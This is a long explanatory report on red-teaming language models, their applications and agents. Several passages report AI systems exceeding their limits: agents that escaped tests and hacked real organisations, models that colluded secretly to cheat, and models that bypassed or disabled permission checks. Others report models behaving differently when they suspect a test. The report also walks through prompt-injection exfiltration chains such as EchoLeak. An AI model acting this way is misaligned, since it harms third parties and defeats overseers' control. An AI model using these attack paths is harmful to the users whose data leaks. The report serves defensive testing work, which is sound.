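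Whether testers know a defence's design can change the result considerably, as it did when Nasr and colleagues attacked the defence MELON with and without that knowledge. A black-box test of limited length may therefore mostly measure how long the design stays secret. Real attackers can take months to study a product, and some used to work for the company.

Attackers differ in their access as well as their knowledge. The Japanese guide distinguishes attacks over the internet, from inside an office and from inside a data centre, and includes employees and contractors among the possible attackers. For systems closely tied into a business, OWASP suggests grey-box testing or an *assumed-breach* test, in which testers start with the access an intruder would have after getting in. For the email assistant, the team could give testers an ordinary employee's account and see what they can get the assistant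 to reveal. This doesn't test how hard it is to steal an account, but it leaves more time to find out what an attacker could do with a stolen one.

### What counts as success, and when to stop

An attack on the email assistant could count as successful when the model repeats the planted instruction, when it tries to send a message, or when the message actually leaves the company. The same set of attacks would produce a different attack success rate under each definition, so the team needs to choose one in advance. The Japan AI Safety Institute also asks teams to decide whether they only have to show that an attack is possible or have to carry it through.

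The number of attempts matters as well, because a model can respond differently to identical input. Suppose an attack works one time in 20 and each attempt is independent. A single attempt will fail 95% of the time, while 20 attempts have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of at least one success. The team would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance. The Institute advises setting the number of repetitions along with the criteria for success. Otherwise, a team could stop testing whenever it likes the result.

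A product can pass the test even if some attacks succeed. OWASP judges it by whether the harm is acceptable given how likely the attack is, and takes into account whether an alarm would let staff respond in time. It warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because testers rarely saw it. The company might therefore accept an occasional rude reply but not a single leaked contract.

The test ends when the team has covered what it planned or has used up its time and money. The Institute cautions that real attackers may still succeed even if every attack in the test failed. The team also needs rules for stopping early. Under the Japanese guide, the team agrees beforehand on how much damage to expect, when to halt, and how to restore anything that breaks. Testers should report an urgent flaw immediately instead of saving it for the final report. They also have to be ready for a real attack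 during the exercise, since staff might otherwise mistake it for part of the test.

### The live system or a copy

The team can attack the live product, a *staging environment* (a close copy used for final checks) or the *development environment* where programmers build the product. The main reason to test the live product is that it has the real documents, permissions and filters. But an attack may slow the service for everyone, and if the system learns from its users' messages, hostile test messages could damage it. The Japan AI Safety Institute tells teams to work out in advance whether they could restore the system.

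Live testing can also leave some risks unmeasured. Attack traffic sets off alarms, so the Institute lets teams ask for some alerts or protections to be turned off during the test. This avoids confusion, but the team then can't learn whether the alarms would have worked or whether anyone would have responded. Testers also have to avoid the most destructive attacks, so they may underestimate the possible damage.

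Testers working on a copy of the product can let the assistant delete every message, then reset the copy and try again. But the copy may differ from the product in ways nobody has noticed, such as an older filter, fewer documents or broader permissions. Kirgis and colleagues found a gap between ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's endpoint, which shows how much such differences can matter. OWASP therefore recommends using the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. It also prefers sending attacks through the product's normal entry point rather than straight to the model, so that the test includes the filters.

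The Japanese guide lets a team choose the environment for each attack scenario. For the email assistant, the team could try theft and deletion on a copy full of invented mail. It could then send harmless test messages between the company's own accounts on the live system to check that the same protections are in place there.

### Keeping the test contained

Moving a test to a separate environment protects other people only if the agent stays inside it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

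Later that month, Anthropic said its models had also left a test and hacked three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). On 5 August, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed more escapes, including one agent that had faked identities to plant malware and another that had broken into a real website (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). The British evaluation included agents running on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

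The OpenAI evaluation measured what models could do as attackers, so it was not a typical test of an office product, but it illustrates a general problem with testing a copy. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the test was a poor guide to what a customer's agent could do undetected. The test also needed stronger containment than the product does, because OpenAI had weakened the models' usual protections. Testers often have good reason to remove safeguards, because they want to know what happens when those fail, but they then need other barriers that work however the model behaves.

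OpenAI's plans include tighter network and access controls across its research systems, several layers of confinement around running programs, and regular security tests of the environment. It also plans more monitoring, including of the reasoning that models write out as they work. Monitoring matters because people may not notice when an agent stops doing what they asked. In spring 2026, a group of OpenAI's models that were supposed to be answering cybersecurity questions colluded to cheat, swapping notes on a secret internal message board. Staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

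The email assistant is much less likely to break into another company, but a successful injection during a test could still send real mail to real customers. Telling the assistant to write only to test addresses would be weak protection, since the test tries to make it ignore instructions. It is safer to have the mail server reject every outside address and to give the assistant invented contacts and passwords that work nowhere else.

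Strict containment makes a test less realistic. Testers can't see how an agent would use the internet if it has no access, and a simulated website may be too crude to reveal much. A team might therefore reasonably connect the agent to a real service, but it should first get permission from whoever runs the service and have someone watching who can cut the connection.

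## Testing the model alone

Before the company's red team attacks the email assistant, it can test the language model underneath by sending text to the provider's endpoint and reading the replies. A company that rents a model usually leaves most of this work to its developer and to outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models. Developers publish many of their results in *system cards*, long documents that accompany new models.

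### What testers look for

The most basic check is whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Testers send harmful requests in single messages and spread over longer conversations. They also send harmless requests on sensitive topics, because a model that refused everything would pass the first tests but be useless. A new model often improves on some topics and gets worse on others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than its predecessor, Opus 5, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. It also answered single harmful requests safely slightly less often, mainly when they were about illegal substances.

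Jailbreak tests start from similar requests, but the tester tries to get past the model's refusal. A jailbreak that works for one question may fail on the next, so testers care most about *universal jailbreaks*, which get round a model's safety rules in general. Someone planning a cyberattack, for example, needs help with dozens of steps, so a jailbreak that works for only one of them is of little use.

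Models can also memorise parts of their training text, such as a private phone number, and repeat them to strangers. Testers try to get the model to repeat such passages, then compare its output with text the developer could have used for training. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. Developers can check for this more thoroughly than outsiders because they have the training data. If the email assistant reveals a contract it has just read, that is a separate problem that depends on which documents the company gave it.

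Testers also put models under pressure to see whether they deceive people or cause harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it had standing instructions to say something it knew was false, it more often complied if it judged the harm to be low. A shop's chatbot with this tendency might falsely tell a customer that a delayed parcel had left the warehouse.

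### The model and the provider's safeguards

Providers often run *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges, alongside a model. Ordinary customers can't remove them, so published jailbreak results often apply to the model and its classifiers together.

Anthropic offers the same model under two names. Fable, for general use, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for vetted organisations, has more permissive ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when someone asked Fable 5 about certain risky topics, the safeguards passed the query to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attack on Fable may therefore fail because of the safeguards, so testing Mythos reveals more about the model itself. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, to learn what the model could do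 if every protection failed.

OpenAI likewise combines trained refusals with classifiers and later review of suspicious activity. It put more work into the refusals for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's refusals therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%, but attackers can still look for requests that resemble those 8.5%.

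### How much expert effort a jailbreak takes

Expert testers read each reply, guess why an attack failed and try something else. Their knowledge of the field also lets them recognise when a reply would be useful to a criminal. But the method is slow and depends on who is available. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that most testing is in English, and cites a Chinese set of attacks that exposed weaknesses English-centred sets had missed.

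Because experts can nearly always find a jailbreak eventually, UK AISI measures how long it takes them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests that began in November 2023. Between one generation of models and the next, the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. The team still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but some companies' models were much better protected than others.

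In 2026, experts could still break newer systems. UK AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that produced forbidden content for every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For the later GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and developed some of them within hours. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of the system card by the security company Penligent, adds that these jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks and did not seem to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them before release.

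These findings come from different models and tests, so they don't continue the 40-fold trend. They do suggest that some of the best-defended models can still be jailbroken in a matter of hours. Needing that much time would probably deter a casual attacker, but not a criminal group. It is also only the time needed by the first person to find the jailbreak. Anyone who receives a copy can use it in minutes, until the provider blocks it.

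Expert hours may also become a less informative measure as finding jailbreaks is automated. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a technique, the effort required depends mainly on how many queries an attacker can send and how quickly the provider notices.

### Automated search

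Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a program developed at Microsoft that pairs an automated attacker with a judge and chooses what to test next from what it has already found. Each round goes through the same steps:

1. The program reads the results so far for each category of risk, such as fraud or harassment.
2. It picks a category and an attack strategy, and may also retrieve a known test case to build on.
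3. The attacking model writes a new test and states what a safe response would look like.
4. The target responds.
5. The judge decides whether the target failed. It also rates how severe the failure is, how far the damage could spread, how easily someone could reproduce it and how confident the judge is.
6. The program combines these ratings into a risk score and saves the full record for later rounds.

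The program measures the target's weakness in a category by the average risk score of past tests there. If three fraud tests scored 2, 6 and 7, the weakness score for fraud would be 5. The program covers every category first and then uses *Thompson sampling* to choose what to test next. It makes a random guess at each category's failure rate, from a range that narrows as results accumulate, and tests the category with the highest guess. A category with few tests has a wide range, so the program still picks it sometimes. If the program always attacked the category with the highest average, one lucky result could draw the whole budget there.

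For every target with a baseline for comparison, this search found more failures than replaying a fixed attack set, and the average risk was higher. Zhang, Lv and colleagues caution that the results don't show how often failures happen in real use, because the program concentrates on areas where the target is weak. Models that were good at writing attacks were not always reliable judges. A second model that reviewed the verdicts mostly agreed on whether the target had failed, but agreed less on how serious the failure was.

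Developers run such searches on a large scale. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, equivalent to about 80 years on a single GPU. Human experts and external testers also searched for gaps, and UK AISI's testers still found the universal jailbreaks described above. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used regression tests to check that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked, then ran new rounds of testing with its latest automated attackers.

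Outsiders can run automated searches too, though usually with less computing power and no access to the model's internals. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, which produced hundreds of thousands of attempts. A panel of five AI models then rechecked every apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed. This rule excludes many false alarms but may also discard some real failures. Using the same panel for all three models makes the comparison fairer.

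### Auditing through simulated conversations

An automated audit tests how the model behaves in a given situation, whereas a jailbreak search begins with something the model should refuse. For example, the model might play an accountant's assistant who discovers that the manager is hiding losses. An investigator model plays the manager and makes up the results of any tool calls, so no real account is at risk.

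Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview consisted of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of its method. The investigator could write the target's standing instructions, write replies for it, and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A separate judge model scored the target on about 30 kinds of behaviour, including safety and honesty.

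Anthropic released an open-source tool called Petri in October 2025 so that others could run similar audits. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, an auditing model conducts the conversations, and a judge model scores the transcripts and flags the ones a person should read. In its first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 scenarios. Anyone can test a new concern this way in an afternoon, but the auditing model's ability limits how realistic the conversations are.

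An audit can detect changes in conduct that a refusal test might miss. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This matters for anyone building an email assistant on it, because strangers often claim to have authority. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

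The main weakness of these audits is that the model may realise it is being tested. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In its audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript. A judge then scored how strongly any awareness of being tested affected the model's choices. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

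In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaved better because it suspected a test, the audit overstated its safety. The model might also have behaved worse, for instance by treating an apparent disaster as fictional. The 43% figure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so it is a reason to trust the audit less, but not to assume that the model is dangerous.

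### Who tests, and what they report

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that internal and external red teams had found no universal jailbreak. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic didn't say whether they had found partial ones. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that, shortly after the launch, an outsider claimed to have jailbroken the model and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

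To settle such arguments, people need to agree on what counts as a jailbreak and how severe it is. Anthropic has since published a draft framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks. Its cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 report no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That is a different claim from finding no universal jailbreak, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the newer models are harder to break.

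Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also engaged external evaluators. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that UK AISI took no part in the tests before release, which was a first for an Anthropic model. The card for the next version has a section on UK AISI testing, according to the contents list in a review by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). When Google released Gemini 3, Mowshowitz complained that it had not named its external testers, which left outsiders unable to judge how independent or competent they were.

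Competitors can also test each other. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some surrounding safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 protected their standing instructions well but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests. A rival's tests are useful because the developer has not spent months training its model to pass them. The rival also has a commercial interest in finding fault, which encourages thorough testing but can make its summary less neutral.

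Since then, Petri has made it possible to compare competitors' models without a formal exchange. Anthropic included such comparisons in its card for Claude Mythos Preview. They require only public access, but a formal exchange can allow deeper testing if the other company lowers its safeguards.

### What the model reveals about products built on it

A weakness in the model can affect every product that uses it. If a model readily accepts users' claims to be administrators, the email assistant, a hospital's booking system and a bank's chatbot may all have the same problem. Finding the weakness once, before thousands of companies build on the model, takes much less work than having each of them discover it. The developer can also retrain the model, which customers usually can't do.

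A product can reduce a weakness in its underlying model or make it worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai website's standing instructions, which included safety guidance, than without them. A company that writes its own instructions might lose some of that benefit.

Testing only the model's text also doesn't show what the model can access. It can show that the model would agree to forward a contract, but not whether the assistant has access to the contract, whether the mail server would block the message or who would receive it. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around broken permission checks to finish a user's task. A model tested alone has no permission checks to work around unless an auditor simulates them.

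One of the escapes that UK AISI disclosed in August 2026 shows how much a model's surroundings can matter. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given it internet access. The cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Without internet access, the same tendencies could have produced a worrying transcript but could not have affected anyone outside the test.

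### When anyone can download the model

OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-5.6 relied on barriers at many points on the path to serious harm, so that an attacker who got past one would meet another. But some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Anyone who does so can switch off any classifiers that came with the model, and the developer can't see what they are doing or close their account.

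Attackers can also change the model itself if its weights are open. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, so someone trying to remove it will probably succeed. How often an open-weight model refuses jailbreaks therefore matters less than what it can do once the refusals are gone. Testers should fine-tune it as an attacker would and record how much data and computing power this takes. A 95% refusal rate would reassure a company that runs the model unaltered, but not anyone worried about deliberate misuse.

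One possible defence is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models removed the intended abilities without doing much damage to other abilities. The filtering might not withstand fine-tuning, because an attacker who can obtain the missing data can try to train the model on it. It still helps if the data is hard to find or the training is expensive, so a test should measure how difficult and expensive it is to restore the abilities.

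Open weights also let testers inspect the model's internal activity, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later and publish results that others can check. A company that runs its own copy also doesn't have to worry that a provider will quietly replace the model.

The developer of a downloadable model can't force anyone to update it. When UK AISI reported jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, OpenAI could change the service for all its customers. If someone finds an equally serious flaw in a downloaded model, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. The most demanding tests therefore have to come before release, and they need to allow for future attackers having better methods and cheaper computers.

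## Testing the application around the model

A company that rents a model for its email assistant can't retrain the model, but it chooses almost everything else, including the instructions, the filters, the documents the assistant can search and the page where employees read the answers. The model's developer has never seen those choices, so the model's system card can't cover them.

### What each part can get wrong

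| Part | What it does in the email assistant | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Tell the model to summarise mail and disclose nothing about other staff | The model ignores them, or repeats them to a user |
| Input filter | Blocks messages that look like attacks | It misses a reworded attack, or blocks ordinary mail |
| Output filter | Removes unsafe links and confidential data from answers | It recognises one way of writing a link but not another |
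| Document retrieval | Finds mail and files relevant to a question | It returns a planted file, or one that somebody has deleted |
| User permissions | Limit each employee to the files they may read | The search ignores the limits |
| Display | Turns the model's text into a page with links and images | Loading an image sends data to an outside server |
| Ordinary software | Handles accounts, attachments and servers | An outdated component lets an intruder in |

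Standing instructions are only text, so the model may not follow them, and users can sometimes get it to repeat them. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that attackers can use leaked instructions to prepare an injection. In its 2026 list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models, OWASP renamed this risk from "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure". The new name covers any background text that the user isn't meant to see, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Testers can assume that all of this text will eventually be read, and check how much harm that would do. Exposing a password would do far more harm than exposing a rule about tone.

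*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack can't. Standing instructions and attack detectors are probabilistic. Access permissions can be deterministic, and so can a rule that the page never loads images from unknown servers. Testers need to know how often attacks get past a detector. For a rule that should always hold, a single exception is a bug, so testers should look for cases its designers left out.

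Permissions can fail when the application searches documents. It usually searches an index, a copy of the documents arranged for quick lookup, which may lack the access limits of the originals. Dehghantanha warns that retrieval can then return documents the user has no right to see. An employee who asks an innocent question about pay might get a passage from a colleague's contract.

The model's answer can also cause problems in the software that receives it. Applications may display the answer in a browser, pass it to a database or run it as a program, and the Japan AI Safety Institute notes that an attacker who controls the answer could then damage those systems too. OWASP ranks improper output handling last of the ten risks on its 2026 list. Prompt injection is first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving the system more power to act than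 is safe (SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in the announcement by OWASP (2026), says this was the first edition to weigh expert rankings against a large body of real incidents. The list is a reasonable guide to where to start, but improper output handling was an essential part of EchoLeak, and a team that stopped testing before the tenth risk could have missed it.

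### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's mail and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a stranger could steal data through Copilot by sending one email. The attack worked if the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if the employee never clicked on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft finalised a patch in May and that Aim Labs published the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no customers who had been attacked through the flaw.

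*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an emailed attack on Copilot got past three protections. A detector screened incoming content for prompt injections but missed this email, which read like an ordinary business request. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but didn't recognise every way of writing a link. Copilot's page loaded images automatically, so an image's address could carry stolen data out. The page accepted images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from elsewhere on request.

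Most of these behaviours are acceptable on their own. An office assistant has to read incoming mail and internal files, pages normally show images, and a service that fetches previews is useful. The leak came from the combination. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" because an outsider's text led the model to use data that the outsider had no right to. Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a single system's access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and ability to send data out. Testers can quickly check whether an application has all three. If it does, they should look for a path between them.

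A team that tested each part of Copilot separately might have passed them all. The detector might have caught the known attacks, the filter might have removed the usual links, and the page would have blocked images from unapproved addresses. To find the leak, the team would have had to follow an email all the way to an outside server.

EchoLeak was new in that nobody had to click anything, but similar leaks had been found before. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling it the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production AI system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant collect inbox data and hide it in a link, which the employee then had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Willison had also seen similar leaks in about a dozen products before EchoLeak.

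The 2024 flaw also shows how a regression test can be too narrow. Replaying the old attack would confirm that the old link no longer worked, but it might miss a differently written link that still did. A better test would check whether anything on the page can send data to an unapproved address. Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its Q assistant by not displaying clickable links. This fix makes the product less convenient, but testers can check it much more easily than a filter that has to separate good links from bad ones.

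Reddy and Gujral worked only from public information and did not reproduce the attack, so their advice on defences is untested. They write that strictly separating outside text from internal documents could have blocked EchoLeak, but their table of defences lists this separation as failing to stop the automatic leak. Their advice on restricting which servers the page can contact is more consistent. Like a limit on an agent's tools, this restriction can work even after an injection has succeeded, and Microsoft says it designs its systems with that aim.

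Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database both described a flaw that an attacker could exploit over the network without an account or any help from the user. But Microsoft scored its severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the database gave it 7.5, or high, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

### A server flaw in a video application

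Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a program that reads and converts video, in an application that used generative AI to process videos. The old version allowed *server-side request forgery*, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests on their behalf. The server can often reach internal systems that the outsider can't. An attacker who uploaded a specially made video file might have reached those systems and gained extra privileges.

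No test of the model would have revealed this flaw, because it was in the program that read the file. Replacing the model with one that refused every harmful request would not have fixed it.

The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment where it could not reach the network. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation limits the damage if someone finds another. After such a repair, testers therefore need to check both the component's version and whether it can still contact internal systems. If they check only the version, they won't notice if a later network change undoes the isolation.

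EchoLeak also relied on a trusted server fetching a URL on another party's behalf, which Reddy and Gujral classify as possible server-side request forgery. A conventional security tester might have recognised this step without knowing much about language models, while a jailbreak specialist could easily have missed it. This supports Sinha and colleagues' proposal to merge the two kinds of red team.

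Some conventional security flaws expose the model's answers without affecting the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot that reconstructed encrypted answers from the lengths of their tokens. The fix was to send the data more securely, since safety training would not have helped.

### How testers examine an application

Testers begin by mapping every place where untrusted content enters. For the email assistant, this includes messages, attachments, shared files and anything a connected service returns. Microsoft notes that a plain text file is enough to carry an injection, and that images and recordings can carry one too if the model accepts them. The Japan AI Safety Institute tested its method on a system that retrieves documents, then added practical advice to its guide, which recommends tracing how information moves between the model and each other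 component.

The team should also confirm that each protection works in normal use. Otherwise, when an attack succeeds, the team can't tell whether it defeated the protection or the protection had never worked.

OWASP advises testers to put a test document containing an instruction into a real source, such as a shared folder, and let the application index it as usual. Testers should first confirm that a search returns the document, then check whether the model follows the instruction. Otherwise, they may conclude that the model resisted an instruction it never received. OWASP also recommends planting instructions in documents that aren't the best match for a question, because search software sometimes returns unexpected passages. After the test, the team can delete the document and search again. If the assistant still finds it, the index or a temporary copy is out of date, and an employee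 who deletes a confidential file may wrongly believe it is gone.

To find leaks, testers can put an invented contract number in a confidential file and then search for it everywhere else. Any match indicates a leak, so a program can do the search, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is "too revealing". But the model might paraphrase the contract or encode the number, so finding no match doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

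OWASP notes that when an attack has effects beyond the model's text, checking where the effect occurs usually works better than scanning the text. One example is ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that its developer fixed in August 2025. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a crafted email could make the feature search a user's Gmail and send data to an attacker's address. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Testers would have had a better chance of detecting the request at a receiving server they controlled.

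**Switching filters on and off.** Running the same attacks with and without the filters shows which part of the application is stopping them. Suppose testers send 100 planted emails to each of two assistants, and two attacks succeed against each one with its filters on. With the filters off, 40 succeed against assistant A and three against assistant B. Both assistants have the same attack success rate in normal use, but A relies much more on its filters, so an attacker who learned to get past them would succeed far more often against A than against B.

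It helps to switch off one filter at a time because two filters may catch the same attacks. A copy of the product is preferable for this. The Japanese guide includes a separate step after the attacks for restoring any protections the team relaxed.

The team can test each user role by signing in as an ordinary employee, a manager and a contractor, and asking for the same marked files each time. If several companies share the service, the team should also try to reach one customer's files from another customer's account. OWASP also recommends querying the search index directly with each user's credentials. If the index returns a passage the user isn't allowed to see, the application fails the test, even if the model declines to quote it. The access control has already failed, and a differently worded question may get the model to reveal the passage.

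Permissions are easier to test systematically than prompt injection. Nobody can try every hostile email, but an application with five roles and eight classes of document has only 40 combinations, and a program can check them all after every change. The Japan AI Safety Institute also suggests checking whether the database contains more confidential information than it needs. Removing a file that the assistant never uses ensures that no user can get it through the assistant, whatever their role.

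**Checking that legitimate requests still work.** As with the bare model, testers also send harmless requests to check that the application handles them properly, which OWASP calls *positive testing*. The most informative requests look slightly suspicious, such as a supplier asking for a copy of a contract or a security officer forwarding a phishing email as a warning. If the company tightens a filter after an attack, it should rerun both the attack and these requests. If employees find the official assistant too restrictive, they may paste their mail into another one that the company has never tested.

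Tools can run many of these tests automatically, but the Japan AI Safety Institute cautions that automated scans often report that attacks succeeded when they didn't. It suggests using the scans to find promising attacks, which experts then verify and adapt to the application before trying them on the whole system.

### How far a result carries

Testing the application shows whether a model's mistake can cause harm. Microsoft counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it affects security, for example by leaking data or causing an unintended action. By that standard, a planted email that only makes the assistant write its summary in rhyme is a successful injection but not a vulnerability.

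Application tests can also expose faults that a test of an agent's multi-step actions might miss. A broken permission can go unnoticed for a long time if the agent doesn't open the forbidden file during a test run. Querying the index directly as a user who shouldn't have access to the file finds the fault much more reliably.

The main limitation is that a pass applies only to the configuration tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that applications built on the same model can be vulnerable to very different attacks. If the email assistant shows answers as plain text, it may be safe from leaks through images, but a sales tool that uses the same model and displays pictures could still be vulnerable. The email assistant could also lose this protection if a designer later adds logos to its summaries.

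Two customers of the same product can have different protections. Microsoft lets organisations label sensitive files and control which of them Copilot may use, so protection depends partly on how carefully each customer labels its files. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a filter that detects emails containing prompt injections aimed at AI assistants and quarantines the clearest cases. It is on by default, but only for customers with certain subscriptions. A company that read about a successful test of Copilot at another organisation would need to check whether its own subscription includes the filter.

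## Testing the agent that takes actions

Once the email assistant can send messages and change files, testers have to judge what it did as well as what it wrote. It might tell an employee that it ignored a suspicious email when it has already forwarded a contract, or report that it sent the contract when the mail tool failed. Testers can check both cases in the outbox.

### What changes when the system acts

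An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Hidden text in a marketing email instructs the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. A filter that scans the summary for dangerous content would not catch this, because the summary contains none.

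Testers therefore need a record of every step. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, write this record as a *trajectory*, (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …), where each *o* is what the agent can see at that step and each *a* is what it does next, including the tool it calls and the details it fills in. To pay a bill, an agent might retrieve it, read the details, verify the account, and then start and confirm the transfer. If the money goes to the wrong account, the earlier steps can show which document misled the agent and where a check could have stopped it. The record is also useful when an attack fails. An assistant that found the confidential contract and attached it, but got the address wrong, came much closer to a leak than one that never looked for the contract.

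Many actions can't be undone, so testers should note whether a safeguard stopped the action or only raised an alarm afterwards. They also need to restore the mailbox after each attempt, because an attack can't steal a message that an earlier attack deleted.

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a way to plant spyware instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, which carries over into later sessions. To check the email assistant for this kind of weakness, the team can have it read a hostile message in one session, then start a new session and make an ordinary request. If the team stopped after the first session, it would record the attack as failed even if the assistant had saved the attacker's instruction for later. The team also has to wipe the memory between tests, or one attack could affect the result of the next.

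Agents can also exceed their permissions when no attacker is involved. Anthropic found that some training environments for Mythos 5.1 had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that it then guessed them in other computer tasks. In very rare cases, the model launched further agents with their permission checks disabled to finish a user's task. Testers can check for this behavior by giving the agent a task it lacks permission to complete and seeing whether it stops and asks.

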